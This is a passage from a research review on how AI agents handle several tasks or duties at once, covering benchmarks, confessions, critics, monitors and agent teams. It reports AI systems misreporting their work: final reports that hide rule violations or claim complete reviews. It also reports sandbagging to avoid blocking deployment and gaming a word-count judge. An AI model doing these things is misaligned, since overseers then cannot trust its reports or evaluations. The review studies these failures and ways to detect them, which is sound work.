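| Gemini 4 Argon | 27% → 69% | 67% → 80% | 0% → 33% | 100% → 100% | 232 → 219 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% → 31% | 33% → 79% | 7% → 0% | 96% → 98% | 621 → 494 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 11% → 18% | 60% → 71% | 0% → 14% | 92% → 92% | 1,966 → 2,074 |

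False alarms are counted in the episodes without patterns, and hazard warnings in those with them.

The request made every agent report more, so the narrow original instructions partly explain why agents stayed silent. GPT-6.1 Sol, for instance, told the owner about the shortcut in 47% of episodes, up from none.

Every agent's success rate on the errands stayed the same or rose, so the dual-task cost was zero or slightly negative. However, success was already between 92% and 100%, so there was little room for improvement and the errands may have been too easy to reveal competition between the tasks. The number of steps, a more sensitive measure, fell by 6% to 20% for three of the four agents.

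Watching for patterns may still interfere with the errands even though steps fell, because one of the patterns is a shortcut that saves steps. When the owner asked for reports, GPT-6.1 Sol, Gemini and Opus used the shortcut more. DeepSeek did not, and its steps rose by 5%. That rise could reflect a small amount of interference that the shortcut hid in the other agents, or it could be chance. The tasks also fail Sperling and Dosher's requirement that the material for one task vary independently of the material for the other. Comparing steps only in the episodes without patterns would remove most of this problem.

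False alarms rose along with reports of the shortcut, but not in the same proportion for every agent. The share of episodes in which GPT-6.1 Sol stated the shortcut rose by 46 percentage points, while the share with false alarms rose by 13. For Opus, both shares rose by about 46 points, so the request seems to have made it more willing to claim a pattern without making it much better at telling real patterns from false ones.

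The scoring of false alarms is sometimes harsh. In the version without patterns, a warning about a hazard that isn't growing counts as a false alarm, even though a puddle beside a power strip is dangerous at any size. Opus's warning in the standard setting counted as a success, and the rules do not require such a warning to mention growth. The same message about an unchanging puddle would have counted as an error.

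The agents still did worst on hazards. Each agent warned the owner in at most a third of the episodes, even though the request clearly covered hazards. Opus gave no warnings at all, and it noted in only 13% of episodes that a hazard was getting worse. By contrast, the earlier Opus model in Shin's study reported emergencies unprompted, even against orders. Shin's emergencies were written out in a short text. The robot had to recognize a hazard in its camera images and compare views from different errands, so a model willing to give warnings could still fail to connect the evidence.

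A limit on what the agent can process during the errands, or a habit of looking only for the requested item, could explain why it doesn't connect them. Rahman and colleagues note that Opus described every surface where an item could be, yet in 13 of its 15 standard episodes it never named any of the objects that revealed the owner's interest. The agents may also have lost track of the request, which the owner made only once, at the start. The harness then compacted the context an average of 1.5 to 27 times per episode. Combining the request with the larger memory would be an easy way to check this, but no setting did so.

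When Rahman and colleagues divided the errands among several robots, none of the owners received a hazard warning.

### Solutions that agents find and don't use

An agent might not report something it sees because it is irrelevant to its task. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) tested how agents respond to an unexpected discovery that is as relevant as possible, a complete solution to their task. They put the solution in the agent's working environment, usually as a file called "solution.sh". For AppWorld, a test of everyday tasks such as managing email, they added a command whose description said it returned the complete solution.

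| Benchmark | Runs in which the agent came across the solution | Runs in which it opened or used the solution |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software bugs) | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld | 91–100% | 0.3–6% |

The ranges cover OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.7 and a version of Cohere's Command A trained for such tasks. All three models are well behind the best systems of late 2026.

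Following orders is a less convincing explanation here, since using the file would have helped the agent do what it was told. The agents might have thought that using the file was cheating, or suspected a trap. Engländer and colleagues had a language model read the reasoning in the three turns after each discovery. It found no case in which gpt-oss-120b or GLM-4.7 suspected a trap, and the agent said it preferred its own approach in at most 5% of cases. On SWE-Bench, the reasoning omitted any mention of the solution in at least 96% of the runs where the agent found it but did not use it. This is good evidence that the agents rarely weighed the option in writing. But what an agent writes is an incomplete record of what affects it, as GPT-6.1 Sol's use of unstated shortcuts shows.

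More reasoning helped on Terminal-Bench, where gpt-oss-120b used 18% of the solutions it found at low reasoning effort and 46% at high effort. In the household test, changing the reasoning effort of GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini made almost no difference, although each comparison rests on only five episodes. A plausible reason is that an agent thinking longer about a programming task can be led back to the solution file, but thinking longer about a missing pair of glasses does not lead it to the puddle.

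When Engländer and colleagues gave agents a file editor as well as the command line, the agents fixed more bugs but used fewer of the solutions they found. The researchers suggest that agents with an editor start editing right away instead of first examining their environment.

A well-timed question partly closed the gap between seeing a solution and using it. When gpt-oss-120b first came across the solution file on Terminal-Bench, it received a message that did not mention the file but asked it to reflect on whether anything it had observed could be relevant. Use of the solution rose from 37% to 53% of runs, and task success rose from 56% to 60%. An explicit instruction to find and run the file raised use to 95% and success to 82%, so the model was usually able to use the solution but often did not stop to consider it unprompted.

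Reflection was a kind of second task in this experiment, and it improved performance on the primary one, much as looking for patterns helped the robots find their shortcuts. Neither result shows how much an agent's own work would suffer if the agent also watched for something that doesn't help with that work, such as a security flaw unrelated to the bug it is fixing.

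## What happens when several tool-using tasks share one context?

Agents usually complete fewer tasks when they handle several at once, but most of the measured loss is work that they never start, leave unfinished or finish too late. They also sometimes apply a rule from one task to another, but there is much less evidence for this, and ambiguous instructions may explain some of these errors. So far, there is no evidence that related tasks interfere more than unrelated ones, although none of the main benchmarks tests this properly.

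### How the jobs pile up

An agent can end up with several jobs because people keep sending requests while it waits for its tools. Tian, Hu and Du (2026), in *Context as a Resource*, simulated this with streams of messages to a personal assistant. One stream begins like this:

| Time | Message |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Add a feature to Click, a Python library for command-line programs |
| 18 s | Extend that feature to one more function |
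| 30 s | How are the running tasks going? Don't stop working |
| 32 s | Look something up in Glenn Burton's account, but don't change anything |
| 62 s | Sort out a mistaken payment request for Tammy Weaver |

Group chat about other matters arrives in between, and a colleague reposts the first request.

Suppose one agent handles all of this in a single context. It first calls a tool to read a file in Click. If a message arrives while the tool is running, the harness holds it until the next step, then adds it to the context along with the tool's result. The harness in these experiments also moves any command that takes longer than five seconds to the background. The agent can then run a second command and get its result before the first one finishes.

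After a minute or so, the context could contain a half-finished feature, test results for an earlier version of it, an instruction to change nothing, and a request that requires a change. The model has to work out from the wording which task each result and instruction belongs to.

### When a rule reaches the wrong job

Tian and colleagues call the resulting error constraint bleed. One of their traces involves Outlines, another Python library:

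1. A message from outside the chat asks for a new data type in the library.
2. While that job is open, the user asks in the chat for a short release report and adds "read-only tracking—do not modify business code".
3. The agent applies this restriction to the coding job too.
4. It changes no files, and the tests fail because the new type doesn't exist.

When the two jobs had separate contexts, the agent that did the coding passed all 84 tests.

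This trace comes from a system in which a coordinating agent reads every message and writes instructions for other agents, so the mix-up happened in the coordinator. Tian and colleagues report the same problem for an agent with a single context but publish no trace of it. In 12 episodes that combined coding with office work and read-only reports, the single-context agent passed 4 and a system with separate contexts passed 11. Both used the model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The researchers also ran five of the episodes with three different models. The single-context agent passed 8 of those 15 runs, and the system with separate contexts passed 14.

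The gap is large for so few episodes, but the paper does not report how many of the failures involved a misapplied rule. The instruction in the trace is also ambiguous, because the report concerned the same library as the coding job and the user never said that the coding should continue. A cautious human assistant might have stopped editing too. The system with separate contexts has a classifier to determine whether a read-only instruction covers only the current request, so its designers had already allowed for the narrower reading. To separate misreading from interference, an experimenter could check whether the failures disappear when the user adds "Carry on with the other task as before."

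Another part of the study is closer to a standard dual-task experiment. Tian and colleagues took ten pairs of features that change the same parts of a program. They split the loss from working on both at once into two parts:

total loss = (score alone − score before merging) + (score before merging − score after merging)

The second part applies when agents work on separate copies of the code and then have to combine them. An agent that works in one folder has nothing to merge, so its entire loss belongs to the first part. Both features passed their tests in nine of the ten pairs when DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash wrote each feature alone, and in seven when it wrote them in one context. This loss of 20 percentage points is a difference of only two pairs, which could easily be chance.

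Sharing a context was even less of a problem for simple tasks. In 30 episodes with two everyday tasks in different apps, such as email and music, the single-context agent passed 28 and the system with separate contexts passed 27.

### Slow replies and missed deadlines

An agent can also answer correctly but late. When users asked for a progress report during a job, the single-context agent took an average of 28.3 seconds to reply, compared with 7.3 seconds for the system with separate contexts. The single-context agent can't reply until it finishes its current step, whereas the other system makes a separate call to the model with a summary of the work so far. The single-context agent's delay is similar to the one caused by the central bottleneck in people, but much longer.

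The message streams separate waiting from mistakes more clearly. Tian and colleagues varied how often requests arrived across three streams with 60 tasks in total. When requests arrived about every 30 seconds, the single-context agent completed 92% of the tasks within ten minutes of the request, and the median wait was 46 seconds. When they arrived every 12 seconds, the median wait roughly quadrupled to 188 seconds, but the agent still completed 90% of the tasks within ten minutes.

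With a deadline, however, waiting can look like failure. Another agent in the same experiment could hand work to subagents, but in one stream it instead spent 12 minutes coding without a break. It completed all three coding tasks, while none of the 17 errands that had arrived in the meantime counted as complete. A table of success rates would show an 85% failure rate, even though the agent had not got to those tasks in time rather than getting them wrong.

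The same distinction matters in AOS-Bench, a benchmark by Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) that compares the same tasks done alone and as part of a changing workload. Tasks such as building software or processing data arrive while the agent is working, and it claims them from a queue. Ten tasks arrive over 20 minutes in the medium workloads, and twenty over an hour in the heavy ones. The agent has 150 or 240 minutes and a machine with four processor cores and 8 GiB of memory. The agent is allowed to use subagents, so its main context holds the queue and the subagents' reports but not necessarily all of the work.

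Since AOS-Bench scores every task in both conditions, the dual-task formula applies, with a whole workload in place of a second task:

| Agent's model | Medium: alone → together | Cost | Heavy: alone → together | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.5% → 79.7% | 2% | 75.5% → 62.5% | 17% |
| Kimi-K3 | 74.3% → 68.1% | 8% | 65.3% → 46.0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 85.3% → 70.9% | 17% | 71.0% → 52.9% | 25% |
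| GLM-5.3 | 74.9% → 53.9% | 28% | 60.1% → 44.4% | 26% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.5% → 54.4% | 32% | 58.1% → 35.4% | 39% |

A scoring flaw exaggerates the losses on medium workloads. Half of these workloads contain two tasks that must write their answers to the same file, and the graders check the file only at the end, so at most one task can pass. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this lowered every agent's combined score by at least 3.9 to 6.4 points. Opus 5 lost 1.8 points in total, so it would probably have shown no loss without the flaw.

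Zhu and colleagues grouped the points lost on heavy workloads by what happened to each task. Most of the loss came from tasks that the agents did not finish, or finished only after the workload had exceeded the memory limit, which earned no credit. These tasks accounted for 7.3 of the 13.0 points that Opus 5 lost. For the other four agents, unclaimed, unfinished and over-limit tasks lowered the score by 16.4 to 25.6 points, about as much as their total losses or more. Wrong answers explain little of the loss, since tasks that the agents completed normally lowered the score by at most 1.3 points and slightly raised it for four of the agents.

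Some agents hardly multitasked. In the heavy workloads, DeepSeek-V4-Pro never had more than three tasks open and left 48% of the tasks unclaimed. GLM-5.3 claimed all twenty tasks in nine runs, but in the other six it worked on only one or two at a time. Kimi-K3 was even more erratic on an extra workload of thirty tasks, completing 30, 6 and 30 of them in three runs with identical inputs. A fixed limit on capacity can't explain the run with six, since the agent completed all thirty in the other two.

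The machine was not usually the obstacle either, since median processor use stayed below 30% while tasks were waiting under four different ways of running GLM-5.3. A simple program that kept two tasks running at a time scored 2.7 points higher on medium workloads than the agent did when it managed the tasks itself, and 1.6 points lower on heavy ones. A better rule for starting tasks might therefore recover some of the loss without changing the model.

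Working on several tasks at once also saved a lot of time. Opus 5 finished the medium workloads in an average of 102 minutes, compared with 213 when it did the same tasks one at a time. Every agent earned more credit per minute with a shared workload than with separate tasks, although GPT-5.6-sol gained only 4% on heavy workloads. A user who wants several jobs done quickly might well accept a few more failures.

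### Acting before the result arrives

A delayed result makes an agent choose between waiting and working on something else. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsyncTool*, tested this with 712 sets of two or three tasks. In one set, the model has to:

- compare two files and rename one of them;
- turn a list of numbers into text and clean up the text;
- look up a social media user, find the user's post about ethics and comment on it.

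The model makes one tool call at a time and labels it with the task it belongs to. The result is not available immediately, so a good agent starts the file comparison, works on the list of numbers, and returns when the comparison is ready. Weaker models often took the next step in the same task without waiting for the result, and sometimes made up the missing information. Some neglected the earlier tasks, and some called a tool from a different task, such as a flight-booking tool in the middle of data processing.

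The best of the 19 models, GPT-4.1, completed every task in only 38.1% of the sets. This looks like a severe failure of multitasking, but a set counts only if every task in it is right. GPT-4.1 completed 67.1% of the individual tasks. If its failures were independent, it would complete this proportion of the sets:

(252 × 0.671² + 460 × 0.671³) / 712 = 35.5%

Here 252 is the number of two-task sets and 460 is the number of three-task sets. The actual score is slightly higher, so the low figure is not evidence of interference.

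Adding a third task made little difference to GPT-4.1 after accounting for the stricter scoring. It completed 48.8% of the two-task sets and 32.2% of the three-task sets, or about 70% and 69% per task if failures are independent. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, both per-task rates are about 65%. The rate for the much smaller Qwen3 8B falls from about 45% to 37%, so the third task may have caused real interference. All of these models are well behind the best systems of late 2026.

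Delaying the results did more damage, at least to weaker models. Llama 3.3 70B completed 21% of the two-task sets when results came back at once and 9% when they were delayed. However, Shi and colleagues report no scores for single tasks with the same delay, so the drop may come from trouble with waiting, such as making up a result instead of waiting for it, rather than from the second task.

In *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026), the delayed results come from subagents. A main agent divides each of 200 tasks among about three subagents and keeps working while they run. One result in each task is a test event, which might correct earlier work, repeat an old report or announce that a subagent has failed. For example, if an older offer arrives after the agent has negotiated a purchase and saved an agreement at $42, the agent should keep the agreement.

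The benchmark scores the handling of this event separately from success on the whole task:

event score = 100 × (process + outcome) / 2

The process part of the score covers whether the agent made the required changes, kept valid work, avoided forbidden changes and checked the result. The outcome part covers the final state. In one run, GPT-5.6 Terra added late requirements to a research proposal and kept the original goals, but never properly checked the revision. It met two of the three process requirements that applied and reached the right outcome, so it scored 100 × (2/3 + 1) / 2, or about 83.

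Most runs went much worse. The nine agents' average event scores ranged from 19.2 for Gemini 3 Flash to 45.1 for Claude Sonnet 5. A program written with knowledge of the right responses scored 96 to 99 in a separate test, so the requirements were achievable. Agents did worst when a report arrived twice (8.6 on average) or a subagent failed (12.2). A run scores zero if the main agent finishes before the event arrives, so these averages reflect both bad responses and failures to wait.

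All nine agents completed fewer tasks when results arrived one by one than when they all arrived together at the end. Their average completion rate fell from 29.7% to 26.0%, a relative loss of 12%. In one failed run, Qwen3.5 27B received a report and gave its final answer while another subagent still had half of the required plans. The agent failed to wait rather than confusing two sets of information. When Zeng and colleagues told three agents to rebuild their plans after every result, event scores rose by only 2.6 to 3.5 points.

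Scoring event handling and task success separately was useful because an agent can handle an event well and still fail the task. Qwen3.7 Plus ranked third for events but seventh for task success. However, this isn't a dual-task experiment in Sperling and Dosher's sense, because the event is part of the task. The benchmark doesn't test the task without the event or each subtask alone. It measures how well agents coordinate parts of one job, which is only loosely related to how much two independent jobs compete.

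### Do related jobs interfere more?

AsyncTool offers the broadest comparison, since some of its sets combine tasks of the same kind, such as several file operations, while others mix different kinds. Averaged over the 19 models, success was almost the same:

| Tasks in the set | Same kind | Different kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 27.2% | 26.1% |
| Three | 15.5% | 14.5% |

The direction of the difference varied by model. GPT-4.1 completed 36.7% of the three-task sets of the same kind and 27.3% of the mixed sets, while GPT-5 completed 21.7% of the same-kind sets and 28.6% of the mixed ones. Tasks of the same kind can share tools, which leaves fewer tools to confuse, and this advantage could hide some interference. The same-kind and mixed sets may also differ in difficulty, which scores for each task alone would help to rule out.

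Some heavy workloads in AOS-Bench contain a second copy of the same task, which is the closest the benchmark comes to including related jobs. Every agent lost less on these repeated tasks than on tasks that appeared once. Results on repeated tasks ranged from a gain of 7.1 points to a loss of 16.2, compared with losses of 15.3 to 25.5 on the others. This difference may have nothing to do with how the model handles similar material, because the copies share a file system and files made for one can satisfy the test for the other.

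Tian and colleagues' feature pairs show no difference. In one context, the agent completed seven of ten pairs that changed the same parts of a program and seven of ten that changed different parts. Another part of their study hints at the opposite of the human pattern. In these episodes, the user starts one job, asks about something else and then returns to the first job. There were 15 episodes of each type:

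| Main job and interruption | Passed in one context | Passed in separate contexts |
|---|---|---|
| Both coding | 11 | 11 |
| Both office work | 7 | 9 |
| Coding and office work | 7 | 11 |

Compared with separate contexts, a single context did worst when the jobs were of different kinds, possibly because the agent carries over a way of working that suits only one of them. But the types use different episodes, and a gap of two to four passes could be chance. Async-RBench does not help settle the question because all the subtasks in a run belong to the same job.

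A better test would cross coding jobs with office jobs and also run each job alone. The agent would need enough time to finish everything, and separate folders would prevent the jobs from overwriting each other's files. The experimenter could then count wrong answers separately from unfinished work, and check whether the wrong answers contain rules or data from the other job.

### Several copies of a model at once

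An agent with one output stream can write only one thing at a time. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (Yakushev, Mazur and colleagues, 2026) removes this restriction with AsyncLLM, a system that runs several instances of one model at once. Each instance writes its own text and can see the others' progress as it happens.

The instances share memory rather than sending each other messages. Each writes to a block that stores the model's internal record of a stretch of text, and a developer chooses which blocks each instance can see and in what order. In models with ordinary attention, the comparison between two tokens depends on the distance between them, so the system can adjust the current token's query to fit each block's position without processing the stored text again. The researchers developed a similar method for models that partly replace attention with a running summary of the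 text.

In one example, a "thinker" works on a problem while a "writer" summarizes its progress for the user. The writer sees the thinker's notes, but the thinker can't see the summary, so the summary can't distract it. A design like this could answer status questions without stopping the work.

In AsyncLLM, one forward pass can produce a token for each of several instances. Yakushev and colleagues tested the system without training the models for it. In 34 monitoring tasks, the agent read a running program's logs and looked for problems such as memory leaks. The results below are for Qwen3.6 35B.

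| Agent | Correct | Forward passes |
|---|---|---|
| One stream, answers at the end | 21 of 34 | 8,452 |
| One stream, may answer early | 16 of 34 | 6,641 |
| AsyncLLM | 19 of 34 | 3,837 |

AsyncLLM got two fewer tasks right than the most accurate version but used fewer than half as many passes. All three agents were told to consider only problems with resource use and to keep their reasoning short. Without that instruction, the model spent so long on unrelated issues in the logs that it fell behind, and its accuracy dropped below 10%. Running several instances at once evidently doesn't stop irrelevant material from taking up time.

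The same approach worked for video and games. On soccer footage, AsyncLLM with Qwen3.5 9B recognized 63% of the time that something worth describing had happened, compared with 53% for Mage-VL, a model trained for live video. In two scenarios from the video game Doom, it reacted much faster than a version that reasoned before every action, while keeping most of the benefit of reasoning. When the models designed their own set of instances, they did well in one scenario and poorly in the other.

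These experiments show that an agent can spend less time waiting, but they don't measure interference between jobs. The instances cooperated on one job, and the researchers did not compare each instance's accuracy with and without the others. A test could give two instances unrelated problems and vary whether each can see the other's notes. If accuracy fell only when the notes were visible, the cause would be the shared text, because each instance would have the same amount of work in both conditions.

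### Evidence from real use

All of these results come from benchmarks. Most of their tasks come from earlier single-task tests, and software controls when each message or result arrives. This setup makes the comparisons fair, but the results don't show how often constraint bleed or long waits occur in ordinary work. Real users can also notice and correct a misunderstanding, which most of these tests don't allow.

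This situation arises in real use. Yakushev and colleagues note that some current coding assistants let users add instructions or ask side questions while the agent is working. The existence of these features doesn't show how often the agents get confused.

However, in the only report from deployed agents that bears on this question, moving subagents' work back into the main agent improved both quality and efficiency. Tian and colleagues cite the report, an October 2026 article by Anthropic. The result may not apply to unrelated requests, because subagents often do parts of a single job. A company with logs from deployed agents could look for interference by comparing similar requests that arrived when the agent was idle and when it was busy. It would have to match them for difficulty, since people may save their hardest requests for when the agent is free.

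## Does giving the second duty to a separate process help?

A separate process can recover much of the information an agent leaves out if it has the same evidence and is instructed to provide what is missing. Splitting the main task among several agents does not by itself recover this information, and it can make safety problems easier to overlook. None of the studies below compares all the arrangements on the same tasks, so the evidence for each comes from a different experiment.

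A company whose coding agent is fixing a login bug could ask the agent for a security report afterwards. It could have a second model check the code that the agent reads. Or it could divide the repository among subagents. The explanations of interference inside a model predict different results for each arrangement:

| Source of interference | Same model, afterwards | Separate monitor | Subagents |
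|---|---|---|---|
| Attention over the context | Remains, because the old material is still there | Falls if the monitor reads only what it needs | Falls, because each context is shorter |
| Shared representations | Disappears, because the report gets its own forward passes | Disappears | Remains in any subagent with both duties |
| Single stream of output | Disappears if the report has its own token limit | Disappears | Mostly disappears |
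| Learned priority | Falls, because someone asks directly | Falls, because monitoring is now a primary task | Remains unless one agent gets the duty |

### Confessions

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to have a model report on its own answer in a separate turn. After the model answers the user, a system message prompts it for a "confession", in which it lists the instructions its answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to do this. A separate reward model scored the confession for honesty alone, and admitting a fault did not lower the reward for the answer.

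In tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it in an average of 4.4% of cases. OpenAI calculates this figure as a share of all cases, so the share of violations that went unconfessed is higher. For example, if a model broke an instruction in 20% of cases, it would have failed to confess 22% of its violations.

Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why a model that cheats on a task might still confess honestly. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task properly and a 50% chance of tricking the judge with a fake solution, so cheating earns more reward. A false confession may also fool the judge half the time, but an honest one is easy to write and verify, and it earns more reward if the judge accepts honest confessions more than half the time.

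OpenAI tested this by training a model with a judge that was bad at counting words. The model had to alternate sentences of 12 and 18 words, and it learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of the wrong length. The same judge scored the confessions, yet the model gradually learned to confess to nearly all of its violations.

Confessing can't make the answer worse within a single exchange, because the model finishes the answer before it is asked to confess. Training a model to confess could still make its answers worse, because it uses the same weights for both. *Split Personality Training* (2026) raises this concern and avoids it with an adapter, a small set of extra weights for honest reporting that is switched off while the model writes its main answer. OpenAI trained a control model without confessions, but its announcement gives no figures for the quality of the two models' answers,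 so it doesn't show whether confession training made them worse.

In their follow-up, Barak and colleagues compared confessions before and after a newer round of training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to admit it had failed an objective and less likely to say it was unsure. When it had behaved well, training changed little. Results got worse on a test of sandbagging (deliberately performing badly). In most of the new failures, the model admitted giving wrong answers but did not say it had done so to avoid a score that would prevent its deployment.

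For the coding agent, a confession would probably include the instruction to report security flaws, which would prompt the model to look again at the code in its context. But OpenAI found that most missed confessions occurred when the model was confused or did not realize it had made a mistake. An agent that read a flawed line without recognizing the flaw may therefore miss it again. Barak and colleagues also point out that a model may answer questions honestly but leave out problems nobody thought to ask about. A confession also comes too late to prevent damage during the task.

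### Does the report need its own turn?

A model can also write its report in the same reply as its answer, but this worked poorly without special training in Rocchia's (2026) *A Concurrent Structured Record Mirrored the Prose It Accompanied*. Rocchia gave GPT-5.6-sol logs of an agent's work in which a search started but never returned results. Each log ended with a question that only those results could answer. When Rocchia asked directly whether any tool call had left data missing, the model said yes for all 110 logs that passed the initial checks.

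In the main experiment, the model answered the final question for 100 of these logs and added a structured record with a section for anything unresolved. Neither the answer nor the record mentioned the missing results in 70 cases, and both did in the other 30. Adding "Be honest in your response" instead of requesting a record reduced the number of answers that omitted the problem from 73 to 9.

Unlike the record, the direct question was asked separately and named the kind of problem to look for. Asking for the same record in a new turn would show whether separation alone helps.

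Ordinary final reports are also unreliable. In *Unfinished-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents break rules while they work, the six models with the most violations disclosed them in 1 to 9 of their 19 or 20 judged runs. The other six disclosed them in most runs. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of the reports on those runs misleadingly claimed a complete review or didn't disclose the gap. Asking the agent again can't reveal a flaw in a file it never opened unless it then opens the file. A separate reviewer can't find the flaw either unless it has its own access to the files.

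### A second model as critic

Shin had GPT-4o mini write a report on the nodule in each of 24 radiology cases, and it left out the unrelated emergency every time. Shin then gave a critic, Claude Sonnet 4.6, both the report and the original description of the scan, and asked it to flag any critical finding that the report had omitted. The critic found the emergency in all 24 cases.

Shin also ran the critic on 24 matched cases with no emergency. It raised false alerts in three of them, or 12%. One was an objection to the assessment of the nodule, and the other two were about the report not stating that certain findings were absent or unchanged. None falsely reported an emergency.

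With so few cases, the true rate of false alerts could plausibly be from about 3% to 32%. Even at 12%, the critic would raise about 12 false alerts for every real one if only 1 scan in 100 contained an unrelated emergency. Doctors might then start to ignore its alerts.

The experiment changed three things at once: the critic was a different model, had a fresh context, and received a broader instruction. The instruction may explain most of the improvement, since GPT-4o mini also reported nearly every emergency when Shin asked it for all significant findings. An experimenter could test this by giving the same broad instruction to GPT-4o mini in the original conversation, to GPT-4o mini in a new one, and to Claude Sonnet 4.6. The cases were also short texts, so the critic had little irrelevant material to search through. A critic that had to review hours of a coding agent's work might miss more.

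### A monitor beside the agent

A critic at the end can't stop an agent that goes wrong halfway through. Khan and Khan (2026), in *The Cognitive Companion*, ran a monitor during the work to check whether an agent was repeating itself, drifting off topic or getting stuck. The agent was Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model, and each run had six reasoning steps. They built two versions of the monitor:

- In the language-model version, a separate call to the same model reads the three most recent steps after every second step. If it finds a problem, the software inserts a piece of advice into the agent's context. The checks took about 11% of the running time.
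- In the probe version, a simple classifier reads the agent's internal activations as it writes. This needs no extra call to the model, and Khan and Khan measured no added running time.

The table compares the quality of the agent's work with and without each monitor on six tasks. Differences are in units of the ordinary variation between runs, and a positive number means that the monitor helped.

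| Task | Language-model monitor | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Liar paradox | +0.71 | +2.04 |
| Ship of Theseus | −0.82 | −0.82 |
| Designing a startup | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Nature of consciousness | +0.43 | +0.87 |
| Choosing a database | −0.82 | 0.00 |
| Designing an algorithm | +0.77 | +0.73 |

The average gain was 0.05 for the language-model monitor and 0.47 for the probe. Each condition had only three runs per task, and Gemma scored its own work, so these averages are weak evidence of a benefit. The probe's best training run used just 35 examples, which the language-model monitor had labeled, and some of the training tasks also appeared in the evaluation.

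Khan and Khan's results for individual tasks don't support their conclusion that monitors help with open-ended tasks and tasks that invite repetition, but not with structured ones. They report an average of 0.00 for the probe on the two structured tasks, databases and algorithms, but the figures in their table average +0.37. They report +0.37 for the language-model monitor on the two paradoxes, but the figures average −0.06.

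The language-model monitor runs in a separate context, but its advice goes into the agent's context, which gives the agent more to process. A monitor that looks for security flaws could avoid this by sending its reports straight to the user. A probe takes less compute, but it can detect only what the agent's activations already represent, so it may miss flaws that the agent doesn't recognize.

### Several robots in one house

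Rahman and colleagues repeated their household test with a coordinating agent and three robots. The coordinator assigned each of the owner's 24 requests to a robot. It had no camera and learned about the house only from the robots' messages.

This greatly reduced the pressure on each agent's memory. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the average number of compactions per episode fell from 24.8 to 2.7, and for Gemini 4 Argon it fell from 5.1 to 1.5. But most of the agents made much less use of the planted shortcuts. The table shows how much more often an agent went straight to the right room when the shortcut worked than when the researchers had switched it off:

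| Agent | One robot | Three robots |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | +23 points | +6 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon | +26 points | −7 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +14 points | +4 points |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +4 points | +5 points |

A shortcut is noticeable only across several requests, and each robot handled only some of them. A robot could have told the coordinator about a possible pattern, but nobody had asked it to.

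No hazard warning reached the owner in this setting. The researchers also found none in the robots' messages to the coordinator, though they could not check GPT-6.1 Sol's messages, which were encrypted. The result shows that shorter contexts were not enough to produce warnings. It is not evidence that splitting the work suppresses them, since single robots had given only one warning in 60 episodes.

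The arrangement split the primary task but did not assign the second duty to any agent. A better test of delegation would give one robot no errands and have it patrol the house for hazards. Another would have all three robots report anything unusual to the coordinator, which could then combine their observations.

### Why teams check less

Leaving a duty unassigned can also be harmful when every agent knows the duty matters. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build a program that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

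In the single-agent condition, one agent built the whole program. In the team condition, a manager divided the work among eight coders, each responsible for one module. All the agents in a team used the same Claude model. The team's program caught a smaller share of sepsis cases than the single agent's program. The gap was 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, 36 with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

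Because the two goals conflict, catching fewer cases also saves money. The teams therefore chose a different balance between the goals, as the student with overlapping classes does by leaving one class earlier. The difference doesn't mean they were less able to detect sepsis.

To find out why teams chose differently, Srinivasan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete program on real data, whether any discovered that it would harm patients, and whether any then tried to fix it. With Mythos Preview, all three happened less often in teams. An agent that has finished its own module may never run the whole program, and if it finds a problem elsewhere, it may leave the fix to another agent. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility.

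They also tried several ways of organizing the team. The first column of figures below gives each one's gain over the ordinary team in sepsis cases caught, averaged over the models. The second gives that gain after adjusting for testing, discovery and attempted fixes.

| Arrangement | Gain | Gain after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 4 points |
| Group chat | 13 points | 3 points |
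| Safety lead | 26 points | 6 points |
| Safety document | 15 points | 14 points |
| Safety lead and document | 32 points | 12 points |

The manager made one of the eight coders the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the complete program and allowed to change any file. Most of the lead's benefit disappears after the adjustment, which suggests that the lead helped by making sure somebody tested and fixed the program. The safety document, which the manager wrote for all the coders, seems instead to have helped by making them more cautious in their own modules.

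Only the combination of lead and document reliably brought teams back to the single agent's level. Telling every coder to take personal responsibility for safety did not, nor did having agents review each other's work, even when told to look for safety problems. A duty shared by everyone is still a second task for each agent, whereas the lead has it as part of its main assignment.

The adjustment is only suggestive, because Sonnet 4.6 knew each program's final results when it read the transcripts, which may have influenced what it recorded. The explanation also fits a second task less well, in which agents built a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation. Teams did 3 to 17 points worse than single agents on this task, but testing, discovery and fixes consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

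### When is a fresh context worth the handoff?

Dividing a task among agents gives each one a shorter context, but information may get lost at each handoff. Anchan and Sen (2026) propose a simple model of this trade-off in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*. In their example, either one agent processes a ledger of L transactions alone, or a chain of agents processes one transaction each.

The model converts ε, the probability that a step fails, into a loss, g = −ln(1 − ε). Losses add up across steps, and the probability that the whole task succeeds is exp(−total loss). The simplest version makes these assumptions:

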